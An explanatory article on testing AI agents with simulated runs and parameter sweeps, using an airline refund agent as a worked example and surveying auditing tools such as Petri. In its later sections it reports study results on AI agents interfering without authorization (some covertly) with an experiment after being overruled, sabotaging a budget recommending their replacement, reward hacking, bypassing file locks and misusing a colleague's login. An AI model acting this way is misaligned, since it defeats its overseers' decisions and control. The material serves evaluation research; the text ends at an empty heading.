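# Simulated runs and parameter sweeps for testing AI agents, and when their agreement misleads

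## What a simulated run is and what a sweep measures

A simulated run is a test in which an AI agent attempts a task in an artificial setting. Software plays a customer, imitation tools replace real ones, and the agent's actions have no effect outside the test. A parameter sweep is a large set of such runs in which the tester varies features of the setting, such as the customer's wording, and counts the outcomes. Developers use sweeps to estimate how an agent will behave after release and to check whether a change has made it better or worse.

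### The agent and the record of its work

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model together with software, called the scaffold, that lets it act. The scaffold gives the model its instructions, passes the model's requests to tools such as a booking database, returns the results and keeps a memory of earlier steps. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, therefore treats a test of an agent as a test of the model and scaffold working together. The agent being tested is called the target agent.

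*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well the rankings from 22 agent benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete model-and-scaffold pairs scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models, considered apart from any one scaffold, scored between 0.148 and 0.841. A good result for a refund agent is therefore a result for that model in that scaffold, and a team that changes either one needs new runs.

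Many agents work in a loop. The model reasons about what to do next, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again, until it finishes the task or hits a limit on time or cost. The Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes used this loop in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Each action is a separate entry in the record, so an investigator can trace where the agent found a piece of information and where it sent it.

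A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the first message to the last action (many papers call it a "rollout" or "trial"). The trajectory is the record of the run, with its messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. *SERA* (2026), a paper on coding agents, makes the same distinction. If somebody doubts the original verdict on a run, people can go back to its trajectory and judge it again.

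### What a simulation has to supply

In real use, an agent that handles airline refunds deals with a customer and uses the airline's tools. Behind those tools is a state of the world, such as which flights left late and who paid what. Eventually, somebody finds out whether the agent did the right thing. A simulated test needs substitutes for the customer, the tools, the state of the world, and the way somebody finds out whether the agent was right.

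A simulated user usually stands in for the customer. This is a second language model that has been told who the customer is and what they want. The two safety institutes wanted their simulated users to resemble people who leave details out of their first message. Part of the test was whether the agent asked the right questions at the right time to get those details.

Simulated tools accept the same requests as the real ones and return plausible answers. They give the agent access to a simulated state of the world. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives the example of a travel environment that holds the true facts about flights, hotels, a calendar and bookings. The agent can learn about the bookings, or change them, only by calling a tool. The simulator consists of the simulated users, tools, files and events.

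Finally, a judge, which can be a program or a language model, examines the trajectory, and often the final state, and labels the outcome. The final state matters because an agent's closing message can be false. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the judge should check whether a reservation exists in the database. A judge of refund runs could check that the agent refunded the right amount and verified the customer's identity first.

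A run's scenario is its situation and goal. For example, a passenger whose flight left five hours late wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. Testers can run the same scenario many times in different versions. Some tests also use an auditor, a language model that invents a scenario and steers it while the target agent acts.

### Why developers simulate

Comparing two versions of an agent on live customers can take days or weeks to give a clear answer, according to Anthropic. Automated tests, by contrast, can be run on thousands of tasks after every change to the software, without involving real users.

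Real runs can also do damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database against its instructions, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Those agents were already in use, but a test on a real system carries the same risk. A Claude model performing practice tasks on live web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

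Simulated runs can also cover situations too rare to wait for. The RAND Corporation, a research firm, estimated in a report covered by Fortune (2016) that comparing self-driving cars with human drivers would take hundreds of millions of test miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The car company Waymo (2026) now generates artificial scenes of events such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Language models pose a similar difficulty. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can give only safe answers in a small trial and still release dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

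A simulation avoids the wait for a rare situation only if somebody builds that situation on purpose. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a different kind of simulation, in which a new model answers the last turn of past conversations. Situations that were rare in the original traffic are still rare in the replays, so a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not turn up in a million replays. A purpose-built scenario can show what the agent does when a bereaved relative asks for a refund on a dead passenger's ticket, but it can't show how often such requests arrive, because the team chose how many times to run it.

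Simulation costs less than harming customers, but it still costs money. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800 in model usage fees.

### The sweep, and an airline's 4,000 runs

Suppose an airline has built an agent to handle refund requests. The testing team writes 40 scenarios and words the customer's request in each one 5 ways, because real customers phrase the same request differently. It uses 2 different language models as simulated users, in case the agent performs unusually well with one of them. It repeats every combination 10 times, because the agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next even when the team has changed nothing.

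That makes 40 × 5 × 2 × 10 = 4,000 runs. Each combination of scenario, wording and user model is one configuration, so the sweep has 400 configurations with 10 runs each, and every scenario gets 100 runs. The judge labels 3,200 runs as successes, so the team reports that the agent succeeds 80% of the time.

In one published sweep, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark whose airline tasks include refunds and changes to bookings. They used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task 5 times unchanged, and also in 5 paraphrases, with altered data formats, and with tool faults injected with a probability of 0.2. Most models handled the tool faults well, but paraphrasing the request hurt some models much more than others, even though it should have made no difference.

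A finding like that is the main reason to vary features deliberately instead of running one fixed test 4,000 times. A sweep gives an overall success rate and also lets the team compare rates between wordings or between the two simulated users. The overall rate doesn't show how failures are spread across scenarios. The refund agent would score 80% if it always succeeded in 32 scenarios and always failed in 8, or if it succeeded four times in five in every scenario. In the first case the airline can send the eight known kinds of request to human staff, but in the second any customer's request may fail.

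No team can vary everything, because each new feature multiplies the number of runs. Testing three versions of the payment tool would take the airline from 4,000 runs to 12,000. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) lists scaffold, model, persona, memory, scenario and random seed among the features a study may vary, and concludes that trying every combination is infeasible. Any feature the team leaves out of the sweep stays fixed at a single value, often one that nobody chose. For example, the airline's 4,000 runs all use the same judge and the same set of simulated tools.

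### Four questions behind the 80%

The airline's managers could take the figure as an answer to any of these:

1. How often does the agent succeed on these 40 scenarios, as tested?
2. How often would it succeed on similar scenarios?
3. How often would it succeed with real customers in the same 40 scenarios?
4. How often will it succeed in next month's traffic?

The figure applies most directly to the 40 scenarios as tested. Even there, the managers must assume that ten repeats are enough to even out luck, which error bars help assess, and that the judge's labels are right. Labels can be badly wrong. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results. A researcher then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible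 to reproduce exactly. After these problems were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%.

To extend the 80% to similar scenarios, the managers must also assume that the 40 scenarios are a fair sample of some larger family. They may not be. The team could have written them from memory, which favors strange cases, or chosen cases that were easy to specify. Extra repeats don't help with this, because they add no new scenarios. Hardy and colleagues treat the tasks in a benchmark as draws from that benchmark's own way of writing and grading tasks, so their conclusions extend to new tasks made the same way. This doesn't establish that the benchmark represents all real-world uses.

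With real customers in the same 40 scenarios, sampling is no longer a concern, because the scenarios haven't changed. The managers now need to assume that the simulated users and tools behave like the real ones wherever a difference would affect the outcome. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that this assumption can fail. The study kept the agent and 165 airline and retail tasks fixed and replaced the simulated user with people. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with the people, compared with up to 77.8% with some of the simulators. The people were paid participants playing a part, with none of their own money at stake in the refund, so they only approximate the airline's customers, though more closely than a language model does.

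Using the sweep to predict the agent's success rate on next month's traffic raises the sampling problem again and also requires an assumption about how often each scenario will occur. The sweep gives every scenario equal weight, 100 runs out of 4,000, but customers' requests won't be spread evenly. The version of the agent that always succeeds in 32 scenarios and always fails in 8 scores 80% in the sweep. Suppose for simplicity that every request next month fits one of the 40 scenarios. That same agent will succeed 50% of the time if the 8 bad scenarios make up half of the requests, and 98% of the time if they make up 2%.

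The mix of customer requests also changes. A storm can fill the queue with cancellations, and customers may learn which phrases get a refund approved. In its own forecasts, OpenAI separates error caused by changes in what users ask after a new model is released from error caused by imperfect imitation of the setting. In its tests, imperfect imitation accounted for much of the error, especially in the worst misses. That is mildly encouraging for the airline, which can improve its simulator but has little control over changes in what customers ask.

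### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose the team repeats the entire sweep and gets 80% again, with nearly the same rate for each of the two simulated users. This will probably reassure the managers, and for some purposes it should.

If a clerk weighs a 20-kilogram suitcase a hundred times on an airport scale that reads 2 kilograms too high, the readings will all fall close to 22. They will differ a little because the belt vibrates and the suitcase never lands in quite the same spot. Averaging them removes most of this variation, but the result is still about 2 kilograms too high. Another hundred readings would make the average more precise without reducing that error.

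Agreement is how close the readings are to one another, and accuracy is how close they are to the true weight. The clerk can judge agreement from the readings alone, but needs an outside reference, such as a weight already known to be 20 kilograms, to judge accuracy. Poor agreement does not prove that the average is off, because a shaky scale with no built-in fault gives scattered readings whose average can be very close to the true weight.

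In the airline's sweep, the vibration corresponds to random error, the variation between runs that averages out as independent runs accumulate. The 2 kilograms correspond to shared bias, an error common to all or many of the runs. For example, the judge might mark a run as a success whenever the agent writes that it has issued the refund, whether or not any money has moved. Every run passes through that judge, so both simulated users and the repeated sweep would agree on the same inflated rate.

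For the airline, the known weight could be a batch of trajectories that staff have checked by hand against the payment records, or a trial with real customers. The choice depends on what the team wants to know. Checked trajectories can confirm that the agent succeeded in 80% of the simulated runs, but its success rate with real customers could still be quite different. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that when several user simulators give the same result, there is less reason to think it depends on one model or prompt, but a claim about real users still needs a check with people.

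## How simulations are built and varied

The airline's team could build its test in two ways. It could write the booking database and the tools as ordinary software and use a language model only for the customer, as in τ-bench. This takes more work, but it gives every run a definite right answer. Or the team could describe a situation in one paragraph and have a language model invent the customer, the tools and everything the tools return, as in Petri, an open-source auditing program. This takes minutes to prepare, but the setting can differ between runs in ways the team didn't specify.

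### A programmed world with a simulated customer

Most earlier tests of tool use gave the agent a single instruction that contained everything it needed. *τ-bench* (2024) instead made the agent obtain information and permission from a person over several messages. A run, as *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes the benchmark, goes roughly like this:

1. A program loads a database of customers and their orders or flights.
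2. A language model receives private instructions about what the customer wants, and plays the customer.
3. The agent, which has the company's policy and a set of tools, either replies or calls a tool. The tools are ordinary code that reads or changes the database.
4. The customer model answers each reply until the conversation is over.
5. A program compares the final database with the one correct final state, and searches the agent's messages for the facts the customer needed.

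The agent passes only if both checks succeed. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

The simulated customer should have only the information a real one would. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software that follows the same plan, the customer model receives the agent's messages but not its reasoning, its tool calls or the database. If the agent writes that a refund is on its way but has not issued one, the customer model cannot detect this. The conversation runs until the customer model ends it or it reaches 30 turns or 20 minutes.

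Checking the final database requires little judgment, but it doesn't show how the agent got there. An agent that cancels the wrong passenger's booking and then restores it could still finish with a correct database. *CRM-Agent-Bench* therefore also checks the order of actions and whether the agent attempted any forbidden ones, including attempts that the tool refused. The final-state check also requires someone to work out the correct outcome of every task in advance, which is why errors in the answer key are so damaging.

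A successor, τ²-bench, lets the simulated customer use tools too, according to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026). In the airline example, a customer might cancel the booking on the website while the agent is still checking whether it qualifies for a refund. The agent then has to notice the cancellation.

### A world invented from a paragraph

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to test AI models for worrying behavior such as deception, flattery and attempts to avoid shutdown. The researcher writes a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of a situation and the behavior to test. For the refund agent, it might read: "A caller who fails the identity check says her father has died and asks for his fare back. See whether the agent pays."

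The auditor makes a plan from that paragraph. It writes the target agent's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation), invents tools for it, and sends the first message as the user. When the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result. There is no database behind the tools, so if the target looks up a booking, the auditor has to write a plausible one and keep later replies consistent with it.

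The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different message from there, so one audit may contain several branches. This makes it much better at finding failures, but the share of audits with a failure can then be higher than the share of single conversations with one. Suppose that at some point in a call the refund agent has a 5% chance of paying somebody who failed the identity check. If the auditor tries that point five times, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful payment is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, compared with 5% for a caller who gets only one try.

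At the end of each audit, a judge reads the transcript and scores it on several dimensions. The current version has 38, each with a score from 1 to 10 and a written reason that cites particular messages, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. This version comes with more than 170 seeds and allows up to 30 turns per audit by default. Running all the seeds takes a few hours. Anthropic's first trial used 111 seeds on 14 models.

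Petri's auditor improvises, so ten audits from the same seed may involve ten different companies, different files and different amounts of pressure on the target. The variation among them therefore comes partly from the auditor. Repeats of a τ-bench task, by contrast, all start from the same database and customer instructions.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that checks each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. The team also revised the old seeds and wrote 70 new ones, for a total of 181. The main aim was to make the audits harder to recognize as tests. As a side effect, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found a likely reason. The opportunities for misbehavior now came later and amid mundane material, and some models missed them,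 so the lower scores did not mean that the models had become more cautious.

Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic also handed the project to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. The new version separates the auditor from the target, so researchers can change one without rebuilding the other. In a standard audit, the auditor writes the target's system prompt and tools. An add-on called Dish uses the separation to run a real coding scaffold, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, in an isolated container with the scaffold's own prompt and tools. This makes the test closer to the agent people actually use.

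Bloom, a companion tool that Petri 3.0 incorporates, takes one behavior, generates a set of scenarios for it, and runs them with Petri's auditor and target. Meridian Labs recommends Bloom for measuring a single behavior reproducibly and ordinary Petri for exploring many behaviors.

### How faithful simulated tools are

A simulated tool can be a hand-written program, a language model that makes up each reply, or a program that a language model wrote after seeing records of the real tool. One way to check a simulated tool is to send the same call to it and to a reference tool, then compare the replies. *SynthTools* (2025) did this for a language-model simulator and 20 programmed tools, and the simulator matched in 151 of 161 calls (94%). Most of the mismatches came from the order in which a tool makes its checks, such as whether it checks the login or the date format first.

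*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates tools for a different purpose, to let an agent rehearse a task before it uses the real ones. Gecko first checks each call against fixed rules, for example that the tool exists and that every required input is there. A helper model then looks for inputs that have the right form but the wrong meaning, such as a company's name where the tool expects a stock symbol. It catches between 63% and 71% of them. If the call passes, a model writes the tool's reply and updates a running summary of the state. For example, if the agent removes one of three apples from a shopping cart, the summary then lists two. A judge compares the summary with the user's goal.

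Simulated tool results can't be checked against a correct reply because none exists, so Zhang and colleagues measured how they affected the judge. They used the benchmark's official checker to sort GPT-4o's attempts at a set of multi-step tool tasks into successes and failures. The judge then assessed the same attempts twice, once with results from the real tools and once with simulated results. With simulated results, its true positive rate (the share of successes it recognized) fell from 96.7% to 91.3%, while its true negative rate (the share of failures it caught) stayed at 87.5%.

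Apply those rates to the refund agent, and suppose that it really did succeed in 80% of its 4,000 runs. With real tools, the judge would report

0.80 × 0.967 + 0.20 × 0.125 = 79.9%,

because the successes it misses and the failures it lets through nearly cancel. With simulated tools it would report

0.80 × 0.913 + 0.20 × 0.125 = 75.5%.

The simulation alone would make about 170 successful runs look like failures. The airline's tools and judge would have different error rates, but the calculation shows why a simulation with fidelity above 90% can still shift a result by several points.

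A stricter test produced much worse figures. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could act as a tool. Each model received the complete state of the environment, the agent's call and the tool's program code, which should have been enough to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored state. The researchers ran the real code to get the right answers. The 400 test cases came from 167 environments.

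The models got the state right 99% to 100% of the time when the call changed nothing, but got the whole state right only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Turning on reasoning mode raised the latter range to 19% to 25%. On a larger set of 1,300 cases, accuracy was 53% to 81% when one item changed and 1% to 6% when five did.

The scoring is strict because one wrong field fails the whole case, and some fields, such as a timestamp from the computer's clock, can't be predicted without running the code. But many errors were plain mistakes. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to mark a task complete on the grounds that it was already complete, although the state listed it as in progress.

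These results don't contradict the 94% in *SynthTools*, because a reply can be right when the state behind it is wrong. When a case involved three or more changes and the predicted state was wrong, four of the seven models still gave exactly the right reply at least half the time. A refund, for example, usually changes the payment, the booking, the customer's balance and the log. A language model playing the payment tool could reply "refund issued" but fail to reduce the amount still owed. The agent would have no sign of the error, and a later call might pay the customer twice.

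Records of how a real tool behaves help a great deal in simulating it. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) simulated personal apps such as Instagram and Slack so that testers could run a benchmark of 173 tasks without using anybody's account. They sent valid and deliberately faulty calls to the real apps, recorded the replies, and had a language model write a program that behaved the same way. They checked the result using 50 real calls to Lark, a workplace messaging and calendar app, half successful and half failed. Before each call, they restored the state the real app had been in, so that a missing contact or calendar couldn't cause a mismatch.

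The program built from recorded calls agreed with Lark about success or failure in 47 of the 50 cases. A simulator built from the documentation alone agreed in 29. It rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, often by enforcing rules that Lark doesn't have, so an agent tested on it would lose marks for some valid calls.

This is a reason for the airline to write the payment tool and the booking database as programs and check them against recorded calls to the real systems. A language model is safer for text that only has to sound plausible, such as a customer's email.

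### What a sweep can vary

Once a simulation exists, almost any part of it can become a parameter. The main choices for the refund agent look like this:

| Feature | Settings the airline might compare |
|---|---|
| Wording | One curt line, or three rambling paragraphs |
| Persona | A patient customer, or one who threatens to sue |
| Tool failures | The payment tool works, times out, or returns old data |
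| Permissions | The agent may refund any amount, or only up to $200 |
| Scaffold | With or without a memory of the customer's earlier calls |
| Model settings | Low or high reasoning effort |
| Auditor | One that only plays the scene, or one that pushes for a failure |
| Judge | A database check, or a language model that reads the trajectory |

Some parameters in a sweep change the agent and others change its surroundings, but the choice of judge changes only the measurement, so adding a second judge requires no new runs. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran 181 seeds with each of 2 auditors, which gave 362 transcripts for each target model. Three judges then scored every transcript, producing 1,086 scores from the same 362 conversations.

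The time of the test can also matter. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes two versions of a model whose misalignment rates seemed to differ by 0.083, but differed by only 0.002 when measured in the same session. If the airline tests the old agent in March and the new one in April, any change in the simulated user, the judge or the model provider's service will look like a change in the agent. Running the two versions side by side avoids this.

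### Grids, random samples and adaptive search

A full grid runs every combination of the chosen settings. The airline's small sweep has 4,000 runs, 10 for each of 400 configurations. Testing three versions of the payment tool would raise the total to 12,000, adding three personas would raise it to 36,000, and adding two levels of permission would raise it to 72,000. With two scaffolds and two reasoning settings as well, the total is 288,000. At ten cents a run, the cost rises from $400 to $28,800, even though each new feature has only two or three settings.

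In return, a grid allows a fair comparison because it tests every setting under the same conditions. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had an auditor continue each of 100 real coding sessions toward 3 kinds of overstepping, with 3 models as the agent. Every model faced the same 100 sessions, for a total of 900 audits. The situation mattered more than the model. Agents misused a colleague's login in 1 to 6 of every 100 audits, depending on the model, but got around a lock on a file in 87 to 94 of every 100. If each model had faced a different situation, the researchers would have mistaken the effect of the situation for a difference between models.

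Branching can make a comparison even tighter. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), an agent first estimated an account balance. The researchers then continued the conversation separately with each of 15 follow-up messages, some of which disputed the estimate. With 9 models and 48 first turns per model, this produced 6,480 second turns. The 15 branches start from an identical conversation, so a lucky or unlucky first estimate affects them all equally. Petri's rollback also branches conversations, but its auditor chooses the branches as it goes, whereas these researchers fixed them in advance.

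If the full grid is too expensive, the team can draw configurations at random. The 288,000-run grid has 28,800 configurations. Suppose the airline draws 4,000 of them and runs each once. Every persona gets about 1,333 runs, and every pairing of a persona with a version of the payment tool gets about 444. That is plenty for comparing personas, or for seeing whether runs with one persona go especially badly when payments time out. But one scenario with one persona and one kind of tool fault would get about 11 runs, which is too few to say much about it. And with one run per configuration, the team can't tell whether a particular configuration fails always or only sometimes.

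The draw can favor some combinations to match real use. If half of real requests concern delays, half of the sample can too. Lim and Neo instead spread their sample across software projects. A purely random draw of 100 sessions would have taken about 31 from a single project, so they picked from each project in turn, with at most four from any one. Their sample covers 41 projects, which makes it better for finding out how agents behave in varied work but worse for estimating how often something happens in the original collection.

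An adaptive search uses the results so far to decide what to run next. Petri's auditor does this within a conversation, and researchers do it between conversations when they rewrite a scenario that almost produced a failure. Adaptive search finds rare problems in by far the fewest runs, but it makes the simple success rate misleading. A team might test the version of the refund agent that always succeeds in 32 scenarios and always fails in 8. The team runs each scenario 10 times, sees which 8 fail, and uses its remaining 3,600 runs on those. The agent then fails in 3,680 of 4,000 runs, or 92%.

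Here the team can correct this by calculating a rate for each scenario and averaging the 40 rates, which gives 80% again. This works because there is a fixed list of scenarios to average over, which doesn't exist when an auditor invents the situations along the way.

### Why one change at a time can mislead

A common way to save runs is to start from a baseline and change one feature at a time. For the five features that the airline wants to add, this requires 8 versions of the original sweep (the baseline and seven alternatives) instead of 72, which reduces the total number of runs from 288,000 to 32,000.

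In its first Petri study, Anthropic removed one element of a scenario at a time to find out why models sometimes reported their employer's wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Taking away the model's freedom to act on its own reduced this reporting the most. Reporting also fell when the company's leaders were no longer complicit or when the wrongdoing became harmless. These results are good evidence about each element within that scenario, but they don't show what happens when two elements change together.

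Suppose the refund agent has these success rates, invented for the purpose:

| | Payment tool works | Payment tool times out |
|---|---|---|
| Patient customer | 80% | 78% |
| Impatient customer | 78% | 40% |

If the team started with the patient customer and the working tool and changed one feature at a time, it would find that impatience and a timeout each lower the agent's score by 2 points. It would then expect about 76% with both. The real figure is 40%, perhaps because the agent normally checks whether a payment went through before replying, but skips the check when the customer is demanding an answer. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The team would not discover it by repeating the three combinations it tested, however many times it ran them.

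Interactions of this kind occur in real sweeps. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave Petri's auditor a real codebase to draw on and measured how readily coding agents backed a bad change when the user pressed for it. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the codebase lowered the average score of DeepSeek V4 Flash from 5.7 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale, but raised that of Grok 4.5 from 3.4 to 5.0. Testing only one of these targets would have led to a conclusion opposite to that from testing only the other, and averaging the two would have suggested that the codebase made no difference. Each average comes from only 20 runs, so the sizes of these effects are rough, but a formal test across all the model pairs also found that the effect depended on which models were involved.

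The effect of permissions can also depend on the model. In Lim and Neo's locked-file test, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 had almost the same results. When Lim and Neo repeated the test with an explicit rule in the project's instructions against editing read-only files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got around the lock, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 audits. An airline that compares models under loose permissions could therefore miss a difference that matters once it tightens them.

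It makes sense, then, to run the combinations that have some reason to occur together. The team probably needs to test angry customers together with broken tools, since broken tools tend to make customers angry, but it doesn't need every pairing of wording and reasoning effort.

### Searching for a failure and estimating its frequency

In a search, researchers look for one convincing trajectory that shows an agent can fail in a certain way, and they may tune the scenario as much as they like to get it. In an estimate, they measure how often the agent fails in some defined set of situations, so they have to choose the situations by a rule that doesn't depend on the results. Anthropic warns in its account of Petri 2.0 that the absolute scores depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behavior, a number it calls "largely arbitrary." Doubling the number of seeds about deception would raise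 every model's average deception score without changing any model.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for agent failures by thinking up situations in which one would do harm, writing them as simulated deployments, running them in Petri and reading the transcripts. When they found a clear failure, they kept the scenario unchanged and ran it 20 times on each model. A GPT-5.5 judge sorted the outcomes, which gave a limited estimate of how often each occurred.

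In one scenario, the agent works on a research project at a fictional AI company. It has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project's leader has overruled it. Twelve models took part, for a total of 240 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without authorization in 19 of its 20 runs. It acted covertly in 11 of those and told the team in the other 8. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the remaining ten models never did so in 200 runs. Open interference was much more widespread. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, stopped or altered the work without permission in 13 of its 20 runs and told the team each time.

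Lynch and colleagues warn against reading these results as a ranking with Gemini 3.1 Pro at the bottom. They developed the scenario by trying it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so it may contain details that happen to provoke those two. A different version might have led a model that scored zero to interfere covertly. Twenty runs per model are also too few for a ranking, and the error bars cover only random variation between runs, not mistakes by the judge.

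But tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.5 had the same treatment and interfered openly in 8 runs and covertly in none. The 11 covert cases are solid evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro will repeatedly interfere covertly in this scenario, which a developer would want to know. They are little help in estimating how often it would do so in ordinary research work, because nobody knows how often that work resembles this scenario.

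The same distinction applies to the refund agent. If an auditor finds a story that gets a refund from the agent 19 times in 20, the airline should fix the weakness at once, but it shouldn't tell its managers that 95% of callers can cheat the agent.

### How much depends on the auditor

An auditor that plays half of the conversation shapes the result. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) adapted Petri to test, in 17 simulated deployments, whether Google DeepMind's Gemini models would sabotage their users' work. They told the auditor either to simulate the setting and watch or to try to bring out misbehavior. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of the simulated runs overall, but in up to 8% when the auditor was told to bring out misbehavior.

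Much of the misbehavior came from models playing along with what looked like fiction, or pursuing a goal too single-mindedly. In one scenario, Gemini had to summarize a budget that recommended replacing Gemini. An investigator agent rebuilt the scenario as a fixed setting and changed the text piece by piece to find the cause. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. More generally, more realistic settings and fewer nudges tended to bring sabotage close to zero.

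That could mean either that the test itself produced the higher figures or that a model will commit sabotage when somebody pressures it, which matters if users or attackers might do the same. The observing auditor is the better guide to routine use, and the pushing auditor is the better guide to what a determined person could achieve. The airline needs both for refunds, since some callers will try to cheat.

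Changing the model behind the auditor can have as large an effect as changing its instructions. Slater and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors to test for reward hacking, which here meant passing an impossible coding task by an unintended workaround. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 1.7 out of 10 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor and 3.9 with Grok 4.5. In a test of obedience to harmful requests, the provider's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from acting as the auditor under two of the three conditions.

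An audit's results also depend on what the auditor has read. When Slater and colleagues gave their auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, records of Grok 4.5 taking a related benchmark, Grok's score for reward hacking rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase came from the benchmark's abstract, which the researchers had included to explain the records. The auditor seems to have worked out from the abstract alone what sort of trap to build. The effect disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking in different terms.

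A real codebase had the opposite effect, reducing the reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 when Grok 4.5 audited another copy of itself. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, had found that giving their auditor similar material made the audits look more real but didn't significantly change reward hacking. Slater and colleagues then ran Kissane and colleagues' scenarios themselves. Their own judges, scoring from 1 to 10, found a clear drop in reward hacking in three of four pairs of models, but the original yes-or-no grader showed only a hint of one on the same audits. At least part of the disagreement therefore comes from the scoring, since a yes-or-no label can't register a target that hacks less flagrantly. It is still unclear whether the codebase makes the target behave better or just gives the auditor less freedom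 to devise a good trap.

If the auditor doesn't push the agent, the agent may never encounter the temptation. In several of Lim and Neo's audits about a colleague's login, the agent never ran a command that would have shown it the login, yet those audits count as good behavior. If the agent had misused the login in 6 of 100 audits but had come across it in only 30, its misuse rate would be 6% across all audits and 20% across those where it had the opportunity. A team can calculate the second rate by having the judge record whether the agent had the chance to misbehave in each run and whether it did.

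## How much results vary from run to run

If an agent misuses a colleague's login in 6 of 100 audits, it probably won't do so in exactly 6 of the next 100. Part of the difference is due to chance, and testers can calculate how much to expect. The result depends heavily on which runs they count as separate pieces of evidence.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favors the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so two runs that start from the same text should be identical.

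Even when a model always picks the most likely token, repeated runs of the same prompt often differ because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the last digits. On an ordinary machine, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference that small can change which one ranks first. A provider's server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects how it groups its sums. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in work quoted by Willison (2025), argued that changes in load, which change the batch size, are the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying outputs.

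A small difference between two runs of an agent can grow, because everything the model writes and every tool result becomes part of the text that determines the next token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. The task was to add a method to Paginator, the class in the Django web framework that splits long lists into pages. Two runs matched for 93 tokens. Then one set out to "search for the Paginator class" and the other to "check the Django source code." The first searched a single file and the second a whole directory. The first eventually put the method in the wrong place and broke the file, while the second solved the task.

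Temperature 0 delays this kind of split but doesn't prevent it. For the coding model DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold, the median split came at token 5 at the model's usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. Across six pairings of model and scaffold, the spread in scores between repeats was larger at temperature 0 in four and the same in two. DeepSWE-preview also solved fewer tasks in that scaffold, 20.4% at temperature 0 compared with 31.4% at its usual temperature.

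*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, gives another reason to test an agent at the temperature it will use in practice. For example, the refund agent might face two scenarios that each depend on a single choice, and choose correctly in 60% of runs of one and 40% of the other. At temperature 0, it would always be right in the first and wrong in the second. The repeats would agree perfectly, but the gap between the two success rates would grow from 20 percentage points to 100, and more repeats would not reduce it.

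### One success in k attempts, or k in a row

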